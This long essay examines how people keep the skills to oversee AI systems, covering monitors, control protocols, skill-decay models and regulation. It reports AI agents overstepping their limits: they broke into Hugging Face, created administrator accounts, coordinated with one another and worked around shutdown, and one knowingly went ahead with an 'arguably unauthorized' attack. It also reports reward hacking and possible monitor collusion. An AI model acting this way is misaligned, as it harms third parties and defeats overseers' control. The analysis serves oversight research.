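Marks and colleagues first taught their model about errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. It had thus learned the general aim of giving whatever answers a reward model would rate highly, whether or not they were good.

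Three of the four teams found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data, using prompts meant to expose the aim, and using tools that pick out patterns in the model's internal activity. All three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

Only one team was in the second condition, so the failure could be due to the team itself. Still, we would expect such a failure if behaviour alone is often not enough to identify an AI's aim, as the July attack suggests. If so, people's ability to diagnose a misaligned AI can depend on their access to it, however skilled they are. Most customers of an AI company have the same kind of access as the fourth team. Wijk and colleagues had an intermediate level of access, since they could read the agents'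 private reasoning but had neither the weights nor the chance to ask questions.

The audit is weak evidence about noticing, because the teams knew to look for something. Airline pilots in a scheduled check have the same advantage. A planted aim is also probably easier to find than an unintended one, because the training data contain the material that put it there, while an unintended aim may have no such obvious source.

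#### Repair without diagnosis

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated AI researchers repaired ten alignment failures. If AI systems can do this reliably, people may not need to diagnose such failures.

The comparison depends on being able to tell whether the repair worked. A driver can tell by driving the car home. After a repair to a misaligned model, people can see that it no longer misbehaves in their tests, but it may have either lost the misaligned aim or learned not to act on it in situations the tests cover. Working out which happened is a diagnosis, much like the one the four teams attempted. People can also repair only the failures they have identified, so ten successful repairs are no evidence about failures that nobody has found.

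People's skills may also suffer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who kept asking an AI to find or check for errors learned least about the library they were using. Researchers who send every alignment failure to an automated repairer would similarly miss practice at diagnosing problems. Nobody has tested this on alignment researchers, and an experienced researcher who studies the repairs might learn from them.

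### Stopping when there is nothing to take over

Nobody had to finish the ExploitGym tasks by hand. Stopping the agents delayed OpenAI's research, but no customers were waiting for the answers. Taking back control therefore didn't require people to execute the tasks themselves, and it should have been easy, as with the review service that anyone can switch off as soon as they notice a problem.

Responders acted quickly, but the shutdown took longer to finish. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had exchanged messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, the company ended all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack to its agents, it shut down one more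 version that staff had since found.

A broken review service stays off when someone turns it off, but a model can have copies running in several places, and its agents can leave behind things that other agents use. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model came across material from the earlier intrusions and used it to regain administrator rights. When moderators on the German wiki began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Stopping such a system can therefore require some diagnosing, because people must first work out where it is running and what it can still reach. The staff in Ukraine learned this when they disabled one account and the intruders carried on with another.

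Keeping an AI switched off is harder when people need the work it does. A company whose AI writes most of its code might switch it off in an afternoon and then lack the staff to replace its output. The July investigation depended on an AI in the same way. If the researchers had decided that they couldn't trust GPT-5.6 Sol, they could have stopped using it at once, but they couldn't have read the transcripts themselves in six days, so they would have needed another model or much more time.

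### Can AI monitors replace human skill?

#### The case that agents wear their overseers down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that a person who supervises agents gradually becomes less able to do so. Regulators and AI companies rely on a person to approve what an agent does. But the agent's plans, actions and results arrive faster than anyone can review them, so the person soon approves by rule of thumb, for instance by assuming that the agent will follow its plan. And because the agent does the work, the person loses, or never gains, the knowledge needed to judge that work.

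Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version of an AI agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth summaries and play down complications, which makes them even harder to supervise.

The first part has decent support. It fits the older research on monitoring, and Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced programmers who described using such rules of thumb with coding agents. The claim about skill is well supported for people who are still learning, but much less so for people with experience. The Norwegian doctors, for example, showed no clear decline after they stopped using AI. Much of the paper's evidence also comes from people who used AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents blur the line between using AI and overseeing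 it, which is fair for a programmer with a coding agent but less clearly true of a security team that watches agents it doesn't work with.

The training loop remains a hypothesis. OpenAI's investigation does show a case where training rewarded behavior nobody wanted. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. But that reward came from a test the agent had tricked, so a more alert human overseer would have helped only by finding the flaw in the test.

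One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission. They accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that tools are enough, since people who are losing their judgement also have to judge the tools' explanations. They still support some automation of oversight, and their proposals include automated checks and AI "guardian agents" that would warn when a person's supervision is slipping.

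#### The case for monitors and a reliable stop

The opposing view is that people should give up trying to keep pace. The July agents produced about ten messages or files a minute, day and night, for five days. No amount of practice would let a person follow that, but an AI monitor could read all of it without getting bored. If the monitor can also stop the agents, nobody has to diagnose the problem first or intervene by hand, so a decline in those skills would matter much less.

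OpenAI is working towards a shutdown that needs no person. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

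Hugging Face's experience supports the claim about noticing, since AI-assisted detection found the attack within days, while OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were involved. OpenAI's own figure is less convincing. The company produced it by replaying an incident it had already studied, using monitoring it had tuned during its investigation to detect this kind of behaviour. The agents were also easy to detect. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The monitor may miss an agent that doesn't write down such reasoning.

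An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. People received an alert on 27 June, investigated it, and advised against stopping. The 30-minute rule seems more valuable than the extra day of warning, because a responder who doesn't understand an alert now has to pause the run, whereas before they could let it continue. Poor diagnosis therefore mostly just delays the company's work. It is still dangerous if a responder wrongly but confidently decides that the alert is false.

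Monitors can also fail, and Gan and Gan argue that good monitors leave people less prepared for a failure. The better the monitor, the less an organisation gains from keeping its staff in practice, so it makes sense to let them practise less. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a mathematical model that uses assumed rather than measured numbers.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
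|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

On average, the organisation with the best checker misses only 8.8% of errors. Just after the checker fails following a long spell of good service, it misses 78.5%, and a misaligned AI that could choose its moment would choose that one. (The model itself assumes that errors don't respond to the organisation's weaknesses, so it can show the opening but not how an AI would use it.)

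If a company stops its agents whenever the monitor is down, it doesn't matter that its staff are out of practice, because there is nothing for them to catch, but this works only if someone knows that the monitor is down. A monitor can fail silently, or cover the wrong runs, as OpenAI's did in July. It might also start to side with the agents it watches. There is no evidence that a monitor has done so, but the July agents did adopt each other's goals. One that had hesitated over an unauthorised action went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues worried that reading such transcripts might make their own analysis model more likely to collude.

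If the system were a misaligned AI, people would have to notice a rare failure in a system that nearly always works, which they do badly, and they would need a way to check the monitor without relying on it. Some plans for controlling AI provide this check by having people audit a few outputs chosen by a weaker but trusted model. Gan and Gan observe that these plans assume an audit always reveals an attack, but whether it does depends on how skilled the auditors still are. In their example, people who had to catch 99% of attacks without the monitor, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of harmless outputs, would need about six times the skill that an organisation with a middling checker maintains. If they could wrongly flag up to 20%, they would still need about four times as much.

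## What keeps each ability alive, and what does it cost?

People who check an AI's output without a monitor need skills that their ordinary work may no longer exercise. Their employer can provide the missing practice, but that practice has to exercise the right ability, and the employer has to pay for it while the automation works well and nobody needs the skill.

### Matching the practice to the ability

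One way to keep people noticing faults is to plant some in their ordinary work without telling them. In the earlier example, one code change in a hundred was faulty, and the reviewer's best threshold caught only about a tenth of the faults. Suppose the company now plants one faulty change for every ten real ones, so that about a tenth of what she reads is faulty. If she adjusts her threshold to match, she catches 46% of the faults. In a thousand real changes, she then finds four or five of the ten real faults instead of one. But the company has to prepare a hundred faulty changes, she has to read them, and she wrongly holds up about 18 sound changes.

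This calculation assumes that she adjusts fully and that the planted faults look like real ones. If one colleague writes them all, she may learn his style. Somebody also has to remove every planted fault before the product goes out. The evidence for the remedy is indirect and comes from the old vigilance experiments, in which people detected more when signals came more often.

Kessel and Wickens found that time spent in control also helps people notice failures later, though time spent watching does little to improve their control. Reviewing some code by hand may therefore maintain both abilities. But their experiment lasted only six days, so employers can't use it to determine how often people need to do the work by hand.

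To practise diagnosing, people need problems whose cause they don't know, and somebody to tell them whether they found it. In drills where they already know the fault, they mostly practise the response. The case for feedback is stronger than the case for unknown causes, because Volz's slide rule students practised every two weeks without feedback and their scores still fell.

People can't easily provide this feedback for themselves. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients. Depending on the task, 95% to 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. Experienced engineers may judge their own performance more accurately than beginners do, but the airline pilots in Gillen's study also overrated their flying.

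Nobody has shown that practicing on unfamiliar problems with feedback preserves the ability to diagnose in people who work alongside automation. The closest evidence comes from medical training, where, according to Gan and Gan, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. It is less clear whether designed exercises can reproduce the range of cases that routine work brings. They also take a lot of work to maintain, because a fault is unfamiliar to each engineer only once. Someone who understands the review service has to keep inventing new faults or collect real failures from other companies that use it.

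To stay able to execute a task, people need to do it by hand regularly with the aids off. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Only two practised with everything off. Following a flight director gives pilots practice at moving the controls, but little at working out the next correction from the instruments. Similarly, a reviewer who reads code herself while the service highlights suspicious lines practises judging lines but not finding them.

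| Practice | What it mainly exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced faults planted in code | Noticing | Finding out why the service missed them |
| Watching the service work | Noticing, weakly | Executing |
| Announced drills on familiar faults | A known response | Noticing and diagnosing |
| Unfamiliar failures with feedback | Diagnosing | Speed at the work itself |
| Regular work with all aids off | Executing, and some noticing | How the automated system fails |

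The last row matters most for a company that relies on a single remedy. An engineer who reads code by hand every Friday may stay excellent at it without knowing that the service cuts off long changes. Practice also doesn't add reviewers, so a company that is short of them has to hire more or decide in advance which changes can wait.

### Why a better checker can leave less skill

Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much practice and training to pay for. It expects its staff to lose skill, and it bears all the harm from every error it misses. So if it lets skill decline, it does not do so out of complacency or because others would bear the harm.

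The model treats human skill as a stock:

skill next period = surviving share × skill now + new skill from practice and training

In their main illustration, an organisation loses 15% of its stock of skill each period, and new skill counts only from the next period. An organisation that adds 0.07 each period settles at a stock of about 0.48, where losses equal additions.

Skill and the automated checker both help to separate faulty work from sound work. The model measures their contributions in units of d′², the square of the sensitivity measure used earlier, so that they add up:

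d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker's contribution

The 0.25 is what people achieve without special training. Staff may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, so the detection rate H satisfies z(H) = d′ − 1.645. With the best checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and the organisation detects 99.3% of errors. When that checker fails, d′² loses the 16 and falls to 0.73, so d′ is 0.85 and the organisation detects 21.5% of errors.

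| Checker | Its contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

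The organisation with the best checker keeps so little skill because more would hardly help while the checker works. If its staff gained one unit of skill, going from 0.48 to 1.48, detection would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points by the formula above. With the least informative checker, the same unit would add about 10 points. A unit of skill would add nearly 16 points once the checker had failed, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Practice disappears before training does because the first few units of training are cheaper.

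The weakness is greatest at the start of a failure. The organisation begins to rebuild its skill at once, and ten periods later it detects almost as much as one that had a poor checker all along. That recovery depends on new skill taking effect after one period. If it took four periods, detection would stay near 21.5% for the first four, assuming that training already under way kept the stock of skill constant.

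All these numbers are illustrative, not data, and the model covers only detection. It assumes that people know when the checker has failed, and it leaves out finding the cause and doing the rest of the work by hand. For the software company, it therefore describes how well reviewers spot faulty changes after someone has noticed that the service is down.

The most important assumption is that skill and the checker can replace each other. It is plausible that only a skilled reviewer can make sense of the checker's warnings, in which case a better checker might make skill more valuable. It is also plausible that a little training is enough to preserve skill, and then a good checker would do less damage to the reserve.

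#### How large the reserve has to be

The starting stock of 1.372 comes from Gan and Gan's separate example, in which an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period and waits four periods for new training. It needs a stock of at least 1 at each of four decisions, but skill is lost only three times because the first decision comes before any loss.

| Decision after the checker fails | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
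|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Starting with 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

A fourth loss would raise the required stock to 1.524. At the main illustration's 15% loss per period, three losses would require a stock of 1.628. Trainees already due to qualify during the gap reduce the requirement, as does any skill staff regain by checking work by hand.

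If the stock is a count of capable reviewers, 1.372 means 37% more people. In the detection model, the stock is part of d′², so 37% more of it raises d′ by at most 17%. An organisation could try to meet the requirement with better reviewers, more reviewers or both, but the 37% and 17% figures aren't interchangeable.

#### Accepting more false alarms, or paying for a minimum

An organisation that has let its skill decline can still catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. If the staff whose best checker has failed are allowed to wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. This lowers their threshold for flagging work but leaves their ability to tell errors from sound work unchanged (d′ = 0.85).

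In a thousand code changes with ten faults, reviewers would catch about five faults instead of two, but would wrongly flag about 198 sound changes instead of 50. Each of those needs a second look, and the reviewers already have more to read than they can manage. Flagging more changes works for a firm that can leave doubtful ones until next week, but much less well for one that has to release everything tonight.

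The organisation could instead require itself to keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, this would add no cost, because the organisation keeps that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it would raise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the cost of 1.203 with the intermediate checker.

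An organisation may still decline to pay for maintaining skill if others suffer from the errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill stock of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects 23% of errors and the second detects 50%. A minimum standard would cost the first organisation more than the second, so the first has more reason to resist it.

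### When trained people can leave

Gan and Gan count departing staff as lost skill but don't model why people leave. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask how the possibility that workers will leave affects how much firms invest in their skill. In their model, a firm has an AI that outperforms the worker when it functions but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the job alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. More involvement lowers output today but leaves the worker more skilled for the next failure.

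In the model, workers lose skill when the AI does the work. They gain it by staying involved while the AI works and by covering for it when it fails. The share of the work they need to be involved in just to keep their skill level is

share = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which workers lose skill and φ is the rate at which they learn. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and φ to 0.5 in one illustration. With those rates, workers need to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, but in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. A more reliable AI thus makes the fallback both less necessary and more expensive to preserve.

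If workers can't leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most. They have the most to learn in this model, and their wages rise least as they improve. The firm stops involving them once they are good enough to serve as a fallback, because more skill would mainly raise its wage bill.

This firm invests less if it expects the AI to fail less often, but not if it only expects the AI to do better work between failures. Gan and Gan find that a more accurate checker reduces investment even if the checker fails as often as before. The results differ because people in Gan and Gan's model still help catch errors while the checker is working, whereas the firm's workers contribute nothing while the AI is working. Reviewing an AI's code is closer to Gan and Gan's case as long as the reviewer finds things the AI missed.

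When workers can move between two firms that pay the same market wage, a firm can attract them by offering jobs that build skill. In the model, an extra unit of skill raises pay most for workers who already have a lot of it. Among workers who are still below the AI's standard, both firms may therefore shift practice from the least skilled to the most skilled. Firms may invest more in skill than they would if nobody could leave, provided workers respond strongly to chances to build it. If workers respond weakly, firms invest less, because part of the skill they build goes to a competitor. Two identical firms may even end up with one training workers and the other hiring them.

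These results are theoretical and treat skill as a single number, so they don't predict which of the three abilities would suffer. But they suggest how competition for staff could keep more people from ever learning a skill. A software company afraid of losing its best reviewers might have them do the difficult work without AI and leave newcomers to approve what the AI writes.

### What regulators require

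An employer left to weigh these costs may keep less skill than the public would want, so some regulators set a minimum. The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are among the most detailed. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they can resume, including a complete tour of the plant and all the handover procedures. The tour and handovers should also update their knowledge of the plant's current state, which practice elsewhere could not do.

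The minimum is 56 to 60 hours a quarter, or about 11% of full-time work. If each of the software company's ten reviewers spent that much time reading code without AI, the hours would add up to slightly more than one full-time job. The company would lose less working time than that, because the reviewers would still be reviewing real changes, only more slowly.

A reactor operator's shift counts if the operator holds a licensed position on the crew and carries out its duties, under the NRC's definition. A quiet shift under automatic control can presumably count. Shifts alone therefore say little about executing or diagnosing, and the rules add training and tests. Operators take a written examination in each training programme, which lasts at most two years, and a practical operating test every year. The standard programme also lists 27 exercises, among them losses of coolant and electrical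 power and the malfunction of an automatic control system. Where an exercise applies to the plant's design, operators perform it every year or every two years, on a simulator if need be. (The NRC can approve a different programme in place of this list.)

Together these rules cover all three abilities to some extent, but they cover noticing and diagnosing less well than executing. Operators can read the list of faults in advance, and the rules don't require any fault to come as a surprise. The required lectures on theory and on how the plant behaves may help more with an unlisted fault. Operators must also keep up with changes to the plant's design. A company whose vendor can replace the model behind its review service overnight would benefit from a similar requirement.

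#### Counting landings

Airline pilots have a simpler minimum under the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, which requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days and lets pilots do them in an approved simulator. The rule stops pilots from carrying passengers after months without a landing, but it doesn't guarantee precise flying. Long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's European study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, a pace of about seven in 90 days and well above the US minimum. Yet the study's long-haul pilots flew less precisely than its short-haul pilots.

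Aviation regulators have tried to increase practice at flying by hand through non-mandatory advice. *Manual Flight Operations*, an alert the US regulator, the FAA, issued in January 2013, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. The FAA reasoned that continuous use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills. The European regulator, EASA (2013), gave similar advice.

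According to NBAA (2013), the US business aviation association, the American alert recommended flying by hand in "low-workload conditions", including parts of the cruise. Those are the safest conditions for practice, but perhaps not the most useful. An hour of steady cruise by hand would have given the 747 pilots little practice at holding their speed in a busy missed approach, or at finding a faulty instrument. Pilots can practise safely in difficult conditions in a simulator, but this takes simulator time.

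Advice also has to change what pilots do. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, three years after the advice. It found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so such records could not show whether practice had increased. The regulator also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient without it.

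In a later alert, the FAA asked airlines to include its advice on manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks, which brings the advice closer to a test of that skill. Another FAA text cites the 747 experiment for the conclusion that cognitive skills such as recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced", although a single test couldn't show how quickly they erode. It then refers to the advice on manual flying, but practising manual flying would mostly maintain a different ability.

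#### Competent people, without a schedule

The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of work but is much less specific about practice. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage if part of the system failed.

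These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Organisations therefore have more than a year to work out what "competence" should mean in practice. A hospital that trained its doctors well in 2027 could plausibly claim to meet Article 26 at first, but if the doctors then worked with AI for five years, the same training certificates would be weak evidence of their competence.

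### A test with the AI switched off

An employer can measure all three abilities without waiting for a regulator. The software company could test its engineers once a year with the review service and every other AI tool switched off. The engineers would work from stored records of the service's decisions, so they could still examine how it behaved.

To test noticing, the company slips batches of these records into the engineers' ordinary handover reports over several weeks. Some batches contain a hidden failure, such as a check that stops partway through long changes, and others are normal. The engineers have to decide whether a person needs to step in. The company counts false alarms as well as hits, since an engineer who reported every batch would otherwise get a perfect score. It shouldn't announce the test dates, because people who expect a fault look harder than they usually would.

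To test diagnosing, the company tells all the engineers that the service has failed, including those who didn't notice. It briefs them on recent changes to the product, so that not knowing about those changes doesn't look like a lack of skill. Each engineer then gets a failure they haven't met before and has to name the cause and choose a response. The company records "I can't tell" separately from a wrong answer, because a wrong answer is more dangerous. Afterwards it explains the real cause, so that the test is also useful practice.

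To test executing, it tells everybody the cause and gives them a queue of changes to review, without highlighted lines or verdicts from the service. It scores how well they separate faulty changes from sound ones, how suspicious they are, and how many changes they finish in an hour. Multiplying that pace by the number of available reviewers shows whether the department could keep up. A careful reviewer who reads two changes a day can pass on accuracy, but the company would need twenty reviewers working at her pace to clear forty changes in a day.

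Giving people the answer to each part of an exercise before the next part begins prevents a weakness in one ability from lowering the score for the next. People get no such help in a real takeover, so the company should also run a few exercises from start to finish without prompts. If people do much worse in those than in the separate parts, they may be starting too late or failing to pass on what they know.

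Reliable scores take a lot of work. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so a fall from 2 to 1 would be fairly clear, but a fall from 2 to 1.7 could easily be chance. At 20 minutes per change, one reviewer would need 67 hours to review the 200 changes in one test. Ten reviewers could split them and spend less than seven hours each, but the company would then have a score for the team and couldn't reliably tell who needs practice.

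Diagnosing is even harder to measure because each case takes longer to prepare. An engineer who can diagnose 60% of failures might well score anywhere from 30% to 90% on a test of ten failures. The company can pool these results too, and use each engineer's score mainly to start a conversation about how they looked for the cause.

Repeating the review part with the service switched on would help to reveal automation bias. Under Gan and Gan's model, the intermediate organisation's staff have a d′² of 2.71 alone and its checker has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96, or a d′ of about 3. If they reach a d′ of only 2.5, the same as the checker alone, the staff are adding nothing. They may be deferring to the checker's verdicts or finding only the faults it already finds. To tell which, the company can hide the verdicts until the reviewers have written down their own, then compare which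 faults each side caught.
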